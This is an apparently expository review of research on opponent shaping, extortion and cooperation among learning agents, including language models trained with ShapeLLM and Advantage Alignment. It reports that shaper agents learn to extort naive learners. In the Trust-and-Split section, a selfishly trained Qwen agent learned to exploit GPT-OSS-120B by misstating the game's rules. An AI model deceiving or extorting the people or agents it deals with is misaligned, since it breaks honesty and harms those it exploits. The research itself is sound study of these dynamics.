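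### Failed reproductions

Before their tournaments, Lee and colleagues tried to reproduce each method's published results, using standards they had written down in advance. LOQA and Advantage Alignment both failed this test in the prisoner's dilemma. LOQA reproduced the published policy in one of three runs with the paper's settings and in none of three with the released code's settings. Advantage Alignment had no released code for this game, so they rebuilt it from LOQA's code. All six runs failed, three with the usual payoffs and three with every payoff raised by 1.5.

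The Reciprocator passed its prisoner's dilemma check in all eight runs with the released code but in none with the formula printed in the paper. Its Coin Game check was uninformative because two naive learners also exceeded the required level of cooperation in one of the two control runs.

Lee and colleagues did not try to reproduce the Coin Game or Commons Harvest results for LOQA or Advantage Alignment, so these failures don't refute those results. The failures could also come from the reproduction itself, which used few runs and a rebuilt program. But the evidence that both methods produce reciprocity in the prisoner's dilemma still comes mainly from the group that developed them. Lee and colleagues left both out of their tournaments, so there is no independent comparison with LOLA, SHAPER or DUOS. The developers' own tests mostly matched finished policies against each other, so they provide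 little evidence of what a co-player would learn from playing against these policies.

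## 2024–2026: why mutual extortion can turn into cooperation

If two players use the same extortionate policy and never change it, Press and Dyson's theorem implies that they end in mutual defection. Yet M-FOS agents that had first trained against naive learners later cooperated with each other. In 2024 Meulemans and colleagues proposed that this happens because an extortionate policy rewards the co-player for cooperating, so when two extortioners keep learning, each gives the other a reason to cooperate more. But agents need a reason to learn extortion in the first place, and in these experiments only naive learners provided one. Learning-aware agents that trained only with each other stayed in mutual defection.

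### Two extortioners that keep learning

Meulemans and colleagues began with memory-one policies and exact gradients. They added 2 to each of the usual payoffs, so each player gets 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. If only one player defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1.

The learning-aware agent kept its policy fixed while a naive learner took a series of gradient steps. The agent then adjusted its policy to raise its total reward over the series, and repeated this with new naive learners that started from random policies. In 32 training runs, agents learned to extort the naive learners, even when the agents had started out always defecting. Press and Dyson's formula for extortion described 64 trained policies well, but it did not describe random policies.

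The researchers then took agents that had learned extortion and trained them against each other. Both became cooperative. The same happened when an agent trained against copies of itself.

Mutual extortion can turn into cooperation because an extortionate policy can reward the co-player for cooperating. At these payoffs, a player can enforce an extortion factor of 3 by cooperating with probability 5/7 after the co-player cooperates and defecting otherwise. Each time the co-player cooperates, it gives up 1 and gets back an average of 2 × 5/7, or about 1.43, so it gains by cooperating. If it always cooperates, it averages 3/7 per round and the extortioner averages 9/7.

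When both players use this policy, cooperation dies out, because each reciprocates cooperation only five times in seven and never cooperates after the other defects. Both average a payoff of 0 in a long game. But each now has a co-player with whom cooperating is worthwhile. According to Wolfe and Plotkin's gradient formulas for policies of this kind, each player can raise its payoff by sometimes cooperating after the other has defected. Once both do so, each also gains by reciprocating cooperation more often. If both follow their gradients at the same rate, they end up always reciprocating cooperation and cooperating after about 30% of defections, so they cooperate in every round.

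Greedier extortioners can stop learning before they reach cooperation. With an extortion factor of 10, the players start by returning cooperation with probability 4/7. As they become more forgiving, their moves depend less on what the other has just done, and their reciprocity falls to one half. At that level, cooperating brings no net gain and the gradients vanish. Each player then cooperates in only about 16% of rounds.

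Neither player in this example looks ahead, and neither did the learning-aware agents in the second stage of the experiment, when they followed the ordinary gradient against each other. Each agent kept its policy fixed during an encounter, so its opponent had no learning to influence. The agents had learned to extort by looking ahead, and naive learning from that starting point then led them to cooperate.

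### Both pressures in one pool

Training in two stages requires someone to change the agents' partners. Meulemans and colleagues found that this is unnecessary in a mixed pool, where learning-aware agents meet both naive learners and each other. Each learning-aware agent follows a weighted average of two gradients. The gradient from playing naive learners pushes it from defection towards extortion, while the gradient from playing other learning-aware agents pushes it from extortion towards cooperation. The learning-aware agents in the pool came to cooperate with each other.

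In the control experiment, again with 32 runs, the pool contained only learning-aware agents, and they stayed in mutual defection. Without naive learners in the pool, only the ordinary gradient remains, so these agents are in effect naive learners themselves and fail for the same reason. The control therefore shows that an agent learns nothing about influencing others from this kind of training unless some of its partners learn while it plays them. It doesn't show that agents able to foresee each other's learning would defect.

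Naive learners also make mutual defection unstable. If learning-aware agents that always defect meet only each other, no one ever cooperates, so none can gain by changing how it responds to cooperation. But a naive learner with a random starting policy sometimes cooperates. A learning-aware agent that sometimes cooperates in return encourages the naive learner to cooperate more, and can then profit from that. Meulemans and colleagues confirmed that the gradient at mutual defection is zero for every part of the policy except the response to cooperation.

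When the researchers started agents in the mixed pool as near-constant defectors, the agents quickly learned to shape naive learners. Cooperation between the agents came later, because shaping naive learners gave them no reason to cooperate in the opening round. Once the agents began responding to each other's cooperation, it became worthwhile to cooperate in the opening round, and cooperation rose abruptly.

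Mutual tit-for-tat isn't an equilibrium in the mixed pool either. Agents that started with it moved to a somewhat different policy that more quickly taught naive learners to cooperate, but these agents still cooperated fully with each other.

### Credit for changing a co-player's mind

An agent needs its co-players' parameters to compute exact gradients. Meulemans and colleagues also developed COALA-PG (co-agent learning-aware policy gradients), which estimates the gradient from play without access to the co-players' policies or learning rules. It also avoids the noisy second derivatives that LOLA needs.

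A naive learner usually plays a batch of B games in parallel, averages their gradients and then updates its policy once. This makes it harder to work out which of the other player's actions led to which rewards. Until the update, each of those actions affects only the game it was played in. Afterwards it affects all B games, because the naive learner uses its new policy in every one. But the effect on each game is small, since the action influenced only one of the B gradients in the average.

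COALA-PG therefore adds up the following quantity for every action *a* in every game *b* of the batch:

∇ log π(a) · (1/B) · [reward still to come in game b this episode + reward in all B games in later episodes]

The first factor is the direction in parameter space that makes the action more probable. The formula averages later rewards over the batch and also divides the current game's reward by B, so the two are on the same scale. It then sums over the games, because each action's influence on the learner is already only about 1/B and averaging would make the signal vanish in large batches. Meulemans and colleagues proved that the resulting estimate is correct on average.

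Suppose an agent cooperates in one of 16 parallel games. It loses 1 point now, but the naive learner becomes a little more cooperative, so the agent later earns 0.1 points more in each of the 16 games, for a net gain of 0.6 points. COALA-PG credits the action with −1/16 + 0.1, or +0.0375, and makes it more likely. M-FOS's policy-gradient rule averages the later rewards but does not divide the current one by 16, so it credits the action with −1 + 0.1, or −0.9. An ordinary policy gradient that treats the 16 games separately makes the same error. Both rules make the agent less likely to cooperate even though cooperating increases its total reward, and the error grows with batch size.

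When two learning-aware agents meet, neither updates between episodes, so the parallel games don't affect one another. In that case, COALA-PG uses an ordinary policy gradient over the whole encounter.

### Results with sampled play

Meulemans and colleagues tested the method in the prisoner's dilemma. They gave each agent a recurrent network whose memory could span an entire encounter of 20 episodes with 10 rounds each. The agents did not know which kind of co-player they faced. The researchers compared three update rules on the same network, with five training runs for each rule.

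COALA-PG agents that trained only against naive learners extorted them. The agents defected little in the early episodes, which led the learners to cooperate, then exploited that cooperation towards the end. Agents using M-FOS's rule defected from the start and earned less.

In the mixed pool, an agent's partner was a naive learner 75% of the time and another learning-aware agent otherwise. COALA-PG agents cooperated with each other while still extorting naive learners. Agents using either of the other two rules did not cooperate with each other. COALA-PG agents also failed to cooperate when the researchers removed the naive learners, so a correct gradient was not enough by itself.

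COALA-PG agents could also get M-FOS agents to cooperate. When each side trained against the other and against naive learners, both averaged 0.85 points, close to the 1 point that full cooperation earns.

Meulemans and colleagues did not test COALA-PG against a more sophisticated learner. They decided not to match it with LOLA because the comparison would have been unfair. A LOLA agent learns about as fast as a naive learner, so a COALA-PG agent could observe many new LOLA agents learning from start to finish, but the LOLA agents could not observe the COALA-PG agent's slower learning. They expected COALA-PG to extort LOLA as it extorts naive learners.

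They also tested COALA-PG in CleanUp-lite, a game in which cooperation takes a sequence of actions. Two players move about a 20-square grid with an orchard on one side and a river on the other. A player earns 1 point for each apple it picks. If there are *P* patches of dirt in the river, a new apple appears with probability 1 − *P*/3 on each move, so no apples grow while there are three or more patches. Players earn nothing for cleaning, and each would prefer to pick apples while the other cleans. A player can also zap the other from up to two squares away, usually freezing it for five moves.

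COALA-PG agents that trained only against naive learners got those learners to zap less and do most of the cleaning. These agents earned more than agents using the other two rules. Their co-players also earned more than the other agents' co-players, because a cleaner river produced more apples. As in the prisoner's dilemma, a learner can do better when exploited by a skilled shaper than when playing with a less skilled one.

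When they played each other, COALA-PG agents from a mixed pool also earned more than the alternatives, zapped less and shared the cleaning more evenly. Naive learners would have taken too long to learn the game from scratch, so each naive partner in this experiment started as a copy of one of the learning-aware agents and then updated its policy after every batch. The naive partners therefore already played well, and they provided the shaping pressure because they learned quickly.

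### How far LOLA should look ahead

LOLA agents cooperate without any naive learners in the pool. This is consistent with the control experiments because each LOLA agent simulates a naive learner, starting from its co-player's current policy. Meulemans and colleagues argue that a short simulation provides both pressures. After one or two simulated steps, the predicted policy is still close to the co-player's real one, so the agent learns both to influence a naive learner and to respond to roughly the policy the other LOLA agent currently plays. If the simulation runs for many steps, the predicted policy moves far from the real one, and only the incentive to extort remains.

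The researchers tested this with pairs of LOLA agents in the prisoner's dilemma, using exact gradients, 64 runs and simulations of up to 20 steps. Agents that looked a few steps ahead cooperated, but those that looked many steps ahead earned little.

To find out whether the 20-step LOLA agents were simply defecting, the researchers froze one agent's policy and trained a new naive learner against it. The frozen policy induced the learner to cooperate on unfair terms. This showed that the LOLA agents had earned little together because each was trying to extort the other.

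Adding the ordinary gradient, which responds to the co-player's real policy, improved the results of the agents that looked far ahead. The researchers gave this gradient more weight in longer simulations. It made up none of the update for simulations of one or two steps, 25% for three, 40% for ten and 60% for twenty.

This result bears on why pairs of LOLA agents cooperated in 2017. Looking ahead helped them cooperate, as did the limit on how far they looked. Zhao, Willi and their colleagues had found that LOLA agents with a low look-ahead rate defect because the predicted benefit of reciprocating is too small. When they look far ahead, the agents see how much they could take from a naive learner and demand it from a co-player that isn't one. Increasing look-ahead, with nothing else changed, therefore moves LOLA agents from defection to cooperation, but then reduces cooperation as both agents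 try and fail to extort each other.

### The partner schedule of M-FOS

The same explanation fits how Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS. They gradually replaced naive partners with other M-FOS agents, and the change was slow enough for the agents to stay close to their best play against the current mix of partners.

According to Meulemans and colleagues, M-FOS agents learned to extort by training with the early partners, and training with the later ones turned that extortion into cooperation. Their experiment with two extortioners reproduced this sequence in simpler agents. The schedule therefore mattered because it gave the agents an incentive to extort before it gave them an incentive to cooperate. Self-play alone would have lacked the incentive to extort.

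It also helps explain why M-FOS and SHAPER earned so little when they played each other in Lee and colleagues' tournament. Both had trained only against naive learners, so they had learned to extort but had never gone through the stage in which extortioners learn to cooperate.

### Agents that adapt within a game

The experiments so far depended on separating naive learners, which update often, from learning-aware agents, which update rarely. In 2026 Weis and colleagues showed that a single agent can fill both roles. They used recurrent networks that took in the whole history of a 100-round game. Such a network can infer how its co-player behaves and adapt during the game without changing its weights (in-context learning). Training changes the weights slowly, over many games.

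Each agent played half of its games against another learning agent and half against a random memory-one policy, with five probabilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The agent had to work out from the play which kind of co-player it faced. The agents did not differentiate through a co-player's learning, plan over its updates or assume a learning rule.

The researchers tried two training methods. Advantage actor-critic (A2C) is a standard form of policy-gradient learning. Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), which they introduced, trains a network to predict the moves, observations and rewards in a game. The agent uses the network to simulate 15 more rounds after each possible move and estimate the reward, Q(a). It then chooses move *a* with probability proportional to

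p(a) · exp(β · Q(a))

where *p*(*a*) is the probability with which the network predicts that the agent will make the move, and β sets how strongly the estimates matter. The agent adds the resulting games to its data and trains the network again. PPI looks ahead within a game, but it doesn't forecast how training will change the co-player's weights.

Agents using either method came to cooperate with each other in ten runs. The random policies mattered because they were so varied that an agent had to learn to adapt during a game. They did not teach cooperation directly by rewarding it. Constant defection is the best reply to about seven in eight random policies that respond only to their co-player's last move, and trained agents did defect heavily against most random policies.

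Weis and colleagues ran two controls. In one, agents played only against another learning agent and ended in mutual defection. For PPI, which normally began training on games between random policies, the researchers also replaced those games with games of random moves.

In the other control, the random policies stayed in the pool, but the researchers told each agent whom it faced. Before each game, the agent received either the random policy's probabilities or a marker showing that its co-player was another learner. These agents also ended in mutual defection, probably because they could keep a separate policy for games against learners. That policy would develop only in games between learners, the same condition that led to defection in the first control. Agents that aren't told whom they face have to start every game with a policy that suits both kinds of co-player.

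### The three-stage test

Weis and colleagues tested the proposed mechanism one stage at a time. They first trained a PPI agent only against random memory-one policies. When they then matched it with fixed policies, it identified each one within a game and switched to the best reply.

In the second stage, the researchers froze this agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it by exploiting the way it adapted within each game. The frozen agent thus played the role of the naive learner in the earlier experiments, although its weights never changed. The PPI extortioner averaged about 0.9 points per round, which was more than the frozen agent earned but less than the 1 point it would have earned under full cooperation.

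In the third stage, two of these extortioners trained against each other. Each encouraged the other to cooperate during a game, and training then strengthened the change. By the end, they cooperated far more than at the start. The same pattern appeared early in training in the full mixed pool, where agents tried to extort each other in the opening rounds and then cooperated more as the game went on.

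The evidence for A2C is weaker. Its extortioner earned about 1.25 points per round against a frozen A2C agent, using an irregular strategy that seemed to exploit that agent's weaknesses. In five runs of the third stage, pairs of A2C extortioners at first became more cooperative, but some later fell back into defection, which Weis and colleagues attributed to unstable training. They also proved that PPI training has at least one resting point under certain conditions, but the proof does not show that this point is cooperative.

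### Where the explanation may not hold

The two studies come from overlapping teams at Google and tested only two-player games. In such games, a player that withholds cooperation affects only the co-player it wants to influence. In a larger group, withholding cooperation may also punish players who have cooperated, which could weaken the incentives behind mutual extortion.

Experiments by Souly and colleagues with three to five players suggest that this difficulty is real. In Stag Hunt and in a game about a shared resource, the group benefits only if enough players cooperate. Adding more SHAPER agents to the naive learners in these games did not raise total welfare. Two SHAPER agents coordinated in three-player games, with one cooperating and the other defecting, but not in larger groups. In Snowdrift, one player who shovels is enough to clear the road for everyone. More SHAPER agents raised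 welfare there because they could more easily leave the work to a naive learner. However, these agents trained in whole groups, so the experiments did not test the mixed pool that Meulemans and colleagues used.

The games were also small. Weis and colleagues used only the prisoner's dilemma, with networks of 128 hidden units. In an interview with VentureBeat, Meulemans nonetheless recommended mixed pools to developers of much larger systems, suggesting that they vary their agents' instructions, training or underlying policies. Neither study shows whether such variety would have the same effect as random memory-one policies.

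It is also unclear how much variety agents need. Simpler partners accounted for 75% of encounters in the COALA-PG mixed pools and half of the games in the study by Weis and colleagues. Both studies compared these mixtures with pools that had no simpler partners, so they show that such partners matter but not how few would be enough. COALA-PG agents also continued to extort the naive learners in the pool rather than cooperate with them.

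Games with several efficient outcomes could be harder still. In the prisoner's dilemma, two extortioners that give in to each other end up fully cooperating. In Chicken, a driver gives in by swerving, which is what the other driver wants. If one driver learns to swerve sooner, the other has no reason to change, so the two could settle into an unequal outcome as they keep learning.

### Foresight and variety

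The controls count against the claim that strategic sophistication produces cooperation by itself. Agents trained with COALA-PG had a method designed to influence learners and the memory to use it, but they did not cooperate when they trained only with each other. They needed simpler training partners, which the researchers chose, but did not need changed rewards or access to each other's parameters. LOLA does not need such partners only because its designers built a simulated naive learner into the update.

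Variety among agents can sometimes lead to cooperation without foresight, as it did in Wolfe and Plotkin's simulations of naive learners with different learning rates. Cooperation in that population could also recover from a disturbance, which they proved impossible when all the rates are equal. The slow learners change so little that the others can adapt to their reciprocity, much as a naive learner adapts to an extortioner's fixed policy. But this worked only in a large population. When two agents train together, foresight still helps because it gives them a reason to develop policies that reward cooperation.

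A self-interested designer might not choose to train an agent against a mix of naive learners and learning-aware agents. An agent that trains only against naive learners has no reason to give up any of what it can take from them. Adding learning-aware agents to its training is useful if the designer expects it to meet such agents later and their designers have prepared them in a similar way.

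## 2025–2026: language models trained to shape each other

These experiments used small networks that began with almost no idea of how to play. Language models, by contrast, pick up human social norms from their training, and they often cooperate in social dilemmas at first. But developers also use reinforcement learning to make them better at tasks, and the same kind of learning led small networks to defect. In late 2025, two research groups tested whether language models can shape each other and whether shaping can keep them cooperating.

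### Why the earlier methods did not fit

LOLA's shaping term depends on how each of the agent's parameters affects the co-player's gradient on each of the co-player's parameters. As Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues note in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, the computation this requires grows with the square of the number of parameters. For two models with 7 billion parameters each, there are about 5 × 10¹⁹ pairs of one parameter from each model. Shortcuts can avoid computing every pair, but the estimates would still be noisy.

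M-FOS avoids these derivatives, but it needs a second network to set or adjust the policy of the first. In the prisoner's dilemma, the second network had to choose five probabilities, whereas a language model's policy consists of billions of weights. SHAPER uses only one network but relies on its recurrent memory. Most language models are transformers, which have no such memory and work from the text in their prompt.

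ShapeLLM follows SHAPER's training plan but puts the memory into the prompt. Piche and colleagues used Advantage Alignment, which leaves the model's structure unchanged and changes only how much weight an ordinary policy gradient gives each move. *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a third approach, building a model of the other player into the training objective to improve strategic reasoning.

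### ShapeLLM

Segura, Hailes and Musolesi introduced ShapeLLM in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, first released in October 2025. Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, and each move was a single letter. A model that produced anything else received one point less than the worst payoff in the game.

The naive learner's prompt contained the payoffs and both players' last moves, so the learner had a memory-one policy, which depends only on the previous round. The shaper's prompt also gave a running count of each of the four outcomes. After seven rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, for example, it might list one round of mutual cooperation, three of mutual defection and three in which only one player cooperated, with a separate count for each player. The counts keep the prompt short however many rounds are played, but they do not record the order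 of the outcomes.

Each training trial had five episodes of 20 rounds. The learner updated its weights after every episode to increase its reward from that episode. The shaper updated its weights only after the fifth episode, to increase its total reward over the trial. Its counts carried over between episodes, and it had no access to the learner's weights.

Segura and colleagues then had each trained pair play 100 games. The table gives average rewards per round:

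| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Learner facing the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03, 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30, 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Modified prisoner's dilemma | 1.00, 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points and mutual defection gives each 1, while a lone defector gets 4 and the cooperator 0. The shaper came close to always defecting against a learner that always cooperated. A fixed extortioner could not do as well against a learner that had found its best reply, because it would have to leave the learner at least 1 point per round, which would limit its own reward to 3.67.

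To reach this result, the shaper cut its cooperation sharply at the start of training, then held it steady long enough to keep the learner cooperating, and finally reduced it again. In Chicken, where a lone swerver gets 1 and the other driver gets 3, the shaper drove straight from early on and the learner swerved. Two naive learners also settled on one driver swerving, but which one swerved varied from run to run.

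These scores come from pairs that trained together, so they don't measure how the shaper would affect a learner it had not trained with. The learner in the prisoner's dilemma could have guaranteed itself 1 point per round by defecting, so it was far from its best reply. Further training might have corrected this.

Segura and colleagues tested whether the shaper's extra information could explain its success. They gave one of two naive learners the outcome counts for the current episode, and both still defected in the prisoner's dilemma. In Chicken, the better-informed learner at first seemed to benefit, earning 2.60 to the other's 1.38. But then they changed the letters that stood for the other player's moves, which changed how that player tended to start, and the better-informed learner earned 1 to the other's 3. A ShapeLLM agent facing the same kind of opponent averaged 2.99.

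This control does not rule out a contribution from slower learning, because both of its learners had the same learning rate. In the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, the shaper's learning rate was one tenth of the learner's, and the shaper updated a fifth as often. Hilbe and colleagues had found that slow adaptation alone can let one population extort another.

The researchers also varied how cooperative the learner was at the start by choosing different letters. The shaper averaged at least 3.95 in the prisoner's dilemma whether the learner began by cooperating about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. Its average fell to 3.50 when the researchers presented the payoffs as a table. When they listed the two moves in reverse order, both models cooperated almost every time at first, and in some runs they never defected. The shaper learned to exploit the learner only after the researchers rewarded it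 for exploring.

### The payoffs decide how the shaper uses its influence

The shaper used the same training method in the games where it cooperated. In Stag Hunt, each player gets 4 points, the highest possible payoff, if both hunt stag. Nine in ten pairs of naive learners learned to hunt hare instead, which gave each player 1 point. A shaper gains nothing by exploiting its partner in this game, and every pair that included a shaper learned to hunt stag.

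In the modified prisoner's dilemma, the researchers raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 and left its payoff for exploiting a cooperator at 4. The learner's payoffs did not change, so it still gained a point in any round by defecting, yet the pair cooperated almost all the time. The shaper influenced the learner to cooperate, but mutual cooperation gave the shaper its highest payoff because the researchers had changed its reward.

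Segura and colleagues also tried rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs. The shaper then cooperated while the learner defected. The sum is 2 points higher when the shaper cooperates, whatever the learner does, so the shaper would lower its own reward in any round where it punished a defector. Mutual cooperation would have given it a higher reward, but the learner had no reason to cooperate because the shaper cooperated unconditionally.

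Every shaper in the October 2025 version played against a naive learner, so the experiments do not show whether two ShapeLLM agents would try to exploit each other or cooperate, as M-FOS agents did after their special training schedule.

### Ordinary training makes language models greedy

Piche and colleagues (November 2025, revised 2026), who include some of the developers of Advantage Alignment, first asked whether language models need shaping at all. They trained open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families by ordinary reinforcement learning, with each agent playing itself and seeking only its own reward.

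They used three games of ten rounds each. The first was the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. They called the moves A and B so that the models would be less likely to recognise the game. The second was a version of the negotiation game that Duque and colleagues had used. Players divide hats, books and balls, knowing what each item is worth to each player.

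The third game, Trust-and-Split, requires the players to talk. In each round they divide ten coins, and each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors. A coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sends one message, and then both state at the same time how many coins they want. If the claims add up to more than ten, the players receive coins in proportion to their claims. Both players then see each other's hand and claim, so either can discover a lie and respond to it in the next round.

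| | Winning hand gets | Losing hand gets | Average over both hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning hand claims ten coins, losing hand none | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Both claim ten coins | 50 | 5 | 27.5 |

A player with the losing hand gives up 5 points by claiming nothing, and the other player gains 50. In the usual prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates gives up 1 point and the other gains 2. Players therefore gain far more from reciprocity here than in most of the games researchers have used to test shaping.

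Ordinary training nevertheless led every model family to greedy play in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model's reward started above the level of mutual defection and then fell to it. In the other two games, Qwen models briefly did better before becoming greedy, while Llama and Gemma models started with low scores and became greedy without first improving. In Trust-and-Split, the trained agents told each other the truth about their hands but still claimed every coin.

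The naive pairs that Segura and colleagues trained in the prisoner's dilemma also ended in mutual defection. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) found a related effect in bargaining when they trained Qwen3-8B to maximise its own profit as both buyer and seller. The trained pairs closed fewer deals, which reduced total gains from trade by up to 14% of the available gains in conditions where one side knew more. When neither side knew the other's limit, another model rated the trained sellers as less honest than before, although nothing in the reward favoured deception. Each bargain was separate, however, so the agents could not reciprocate.

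### Advantage Alignment for conversations

Advantage Alignment adds an alignment term that requires estimates of both players' advantages. The original method got these estimates from value networks, which tend to be unreliable in language-model training, so Piche and colleagues estimated the advantages by comparing games instead.

A common way to train language models is to sample several answers to the same prompt and reinforce those that score above the average. In a long conversation this becomes expensive, because every turn creates a new prompt from which the program would have to sample several continuations. Piche and colleagues instead started several complete games from the same random seed, so that the players received the same hands in the same order. For game *k* in a group of *K*, the advantage at round *t* is

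A(t) = G_k(t) − average of G(t) over the other K − 1 games

where G(t) is the agent's discounted reward from round *t* onwards. Suppose an agent can still expect 200 points in one game, while the figures for the other three are 170, 180 and 190. The advantage is then 200 − 180 = 20. Because luck with the hands is the same in all four games, the difference comes from what the players said and did. The researchers calculated both players' advantages this way and put them into the Advantage Alignment formula.

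They also kept a buffer of past agents. In half the games, the agent played an earlier version of itself, which made it less likely to learn a policy that worked only against its latest copy. Each agent was a small set of weights added to a shared model, so storing many of them took little space.

Training still requires the co-player's rewards, which competing companies would be unlikely to share. The researchers also chose the strength of the alignment term, β, separately for each game, taking the smallest of three values that reliably prevented greedy play. If β was too large, agents could increase the alignment term by doing badly themselves, because it multiplies an agent's past advantages by the co-player's present advantage, and the product is positive when both are negative.

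### What the trained agents did

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct agents with Advantage Alignment. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents learned something like tit-for-tat. They cooperated with copies of themselves and with constant cooperators, and against constant defectors they lost mainly in the first round.

The researchers then removed one part of the method at a time, with three training runs for each version. The table shows average rewards per round in self-play:

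| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Dividing items | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| No past agents | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| No group baseline | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| No alignment term | 1.00 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

In all three games, every run became greedy without the alignment term, even though the agents still played against themselves and their past versions. Playing against past versions mattered most when the agents divided items. The group baseline mattered most in Trust-and-Split, where private hands and free conversation made rewards noisier. The baseline makes no difference in the prisoner's dilemma because that game has no chance events.

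Past versions of an agent are also less varied partners than the random policies that led agents to cooperate in Weis and colleagues' experiments. This may be why the buffer alone did not produce cooperation, though the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

For Trust-and-Split, the researchers also trained two kinds of agent for comparison. Cooperators learned from the sum of both players' rewards, and greedy agents learned only from their own. These are the average rewards, with eight training runs for each kind of agent:

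| First agent | Second agent | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage Alignment | Copy of itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy agent | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Cooperator | Copy of itself | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperator | Greedy agent | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Greedy agent | Copy of itself | 27.5 | 27.5 |

Agents trained with shared rewards did best in self-play but could be exploited, as Lerer and Peysakhovich had found in Coins. The Advantage Alignment agents gained somewhat less from cooperation but were much better protected against exploitation.

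These averages combine training runs with different outcomes. Two of the eight runs became greedy. If those two earned 27.5 in self-play, the other six averaged about 46, not far below the maximum of 50. In the failed runs, the probabilities the model assigned to its words when generating them no longer matched those used in training. The updates became unreliable, and the model began to break the required answer format.

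The failed runs also affect the average scores against cooperators. Piche and colleagues describe their agents as partly exploiting unconditional cooperators, scoring 44.9 points to the cooperators' 37.1. If the two greedy runs took as much from cooperators as ordinary greedy agents did, the other six averaged about 43 points for each side, so they did not exploit cooperators. When dividing items, Advantage Alignment agents averaged 134 points against 102.7 for constant cooperators. The same calculation gives the successful runs about 131 points to the cooperators' 114, so they probably did exploit cooperators in that game.

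The method may also depend on the model. When the researchers trained Olmo3 7B Instruct on Trust-and-Split with the settings they had chosen for Qwen-2.5, all three runs diverged after roughly 400 training steps, and the model's answers became malformed. Settings tuned for Olmo3 might have worked, but the evidence for cooperation comes only from Qwen-2.5.

All the games had two players, so the experiments do not show whether language models trained this way would cooperate in larger groups. With more players, the formula can lead an agent to punish players who did not cause its losses.

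### A small trained model against a large untrained one

An agent that cooperates with its copies could still be exploited by a co-player that learns how it behaves. Piche and colleagues tested this by freezing one agent and training a selfish Qwen-2.5-7B agent against it in Trust-and-Split.

The researchers first trained the selfish agent with a frozen partner, GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters, set to low reasoning effort. The agent did poorly for about 50 training steps, then began to earn more at the larger model's expense. It sometimes did this by misstating the rules. When it held scissors and GPT-OSS-120B held rock, it could claim that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins. GPT-OSS-120B accepted such claims without checking them and used its reasoning for arithmetic instead. In the only run against GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model,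 the agent also learned to exploit its partner.

Selfish agents learned to cooperate when trained against frozen Advantage Alignment agents. In the table, a greedy agent averages a reward of 30.0 against an Advantage Alignment agent, while a cooperator averages 37.1. So a selfish learner that starts out greedy gains by becoming more cooperative, even though its partner no longer learns.

Both partners had frozen weights, and the one that resisted exploitation was much smaller than GPT-OSS-120B. Its policy protected it by withdrawing cooperation from greedy players and restoring it when they cooperated again. GPT-OSS-120B had no training in this game, while its opponent had practiced for many rounds against GPT-OSS-120B specifically. *SODE* (2026), a set of tests for language models in repeated dilemmas, likewise reports that models trained only to follow instructions can remain too cooperative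 and easy to exploit.

Instructions did not fully replace training. When Piche and colleagues told an untrained model to play tit-for-tat and explained how, it did so in the prisoner's dilemma, but in the other two games it cooperated less robustly than the trained agents. Defection is harder to recognise in those games because a player has to judge whether a claim was fair given what the coins or items were worth to each side.

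Practice can also produce skills that work on unfamiliar opponents. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to bargain as a buyer. It was rewarded for the share of possible savings it captured and penalized for breaking its budget. On new products it averaged 0.77, compared with 0.40 for GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort and 0.01 for the Qwen model before training.

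The trained buyer also did better than GPT-5.4 against a GPT-5.4 seller, which it had never faced in training. It averaged 0.41, compared with 0.18 for GPT-5.4 as the buyer. But it reached a deal in only 75% of these negotiations, compared with 91% for GPT-5.4. Before training, the same Qwen model had reached a deal in 60.5%, so training increased both its deal rate and its share of the gains.

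## 2019–2026: whether better reasoners cooperate more

The language models trained with Advantage Alignment learned reciprocity by playing many games. A good general reasoner might not need this practice, because it could work out from the payoffs when reciprocity is worthwhile. Experiments on people support this idea for repeated games. Experiments on language models have often found that reasoning reduces cooperation, but many of these experiments used games in which a selfish player does best by defecting.

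### Intelligence and cooperation among people

Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, tested whether more intelligent people cooperate more with each other. They gave university students the Raven test, a test of completing visual patterns, and divided them into higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups without telling them how the groups were chosen. Two days later, the students played the repeated prisoner's dilemma within their groups, with a new anonymous partner for each game. If both players cooperated, each got 48 points, and if both defected, each got 25. If only one defected, the defector got 50 and the cooperator 12. After every round there was a 75% chance of another.

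Higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups cooperated about equally often at first. By the end, cooperation had risen to 80–90% in the higher-scoring groups but was only about 40% in the lower-scoring ones.

Proto and colleagues asked the students whether they cooperated because it felt right or made them feel nice. The higher and lower scorers gave similar answers, so the higher scorers were not simply kinder. When the chance of another round was only 50%, cooperation was low in both groups, except in one higher-scoring session, where it rose.

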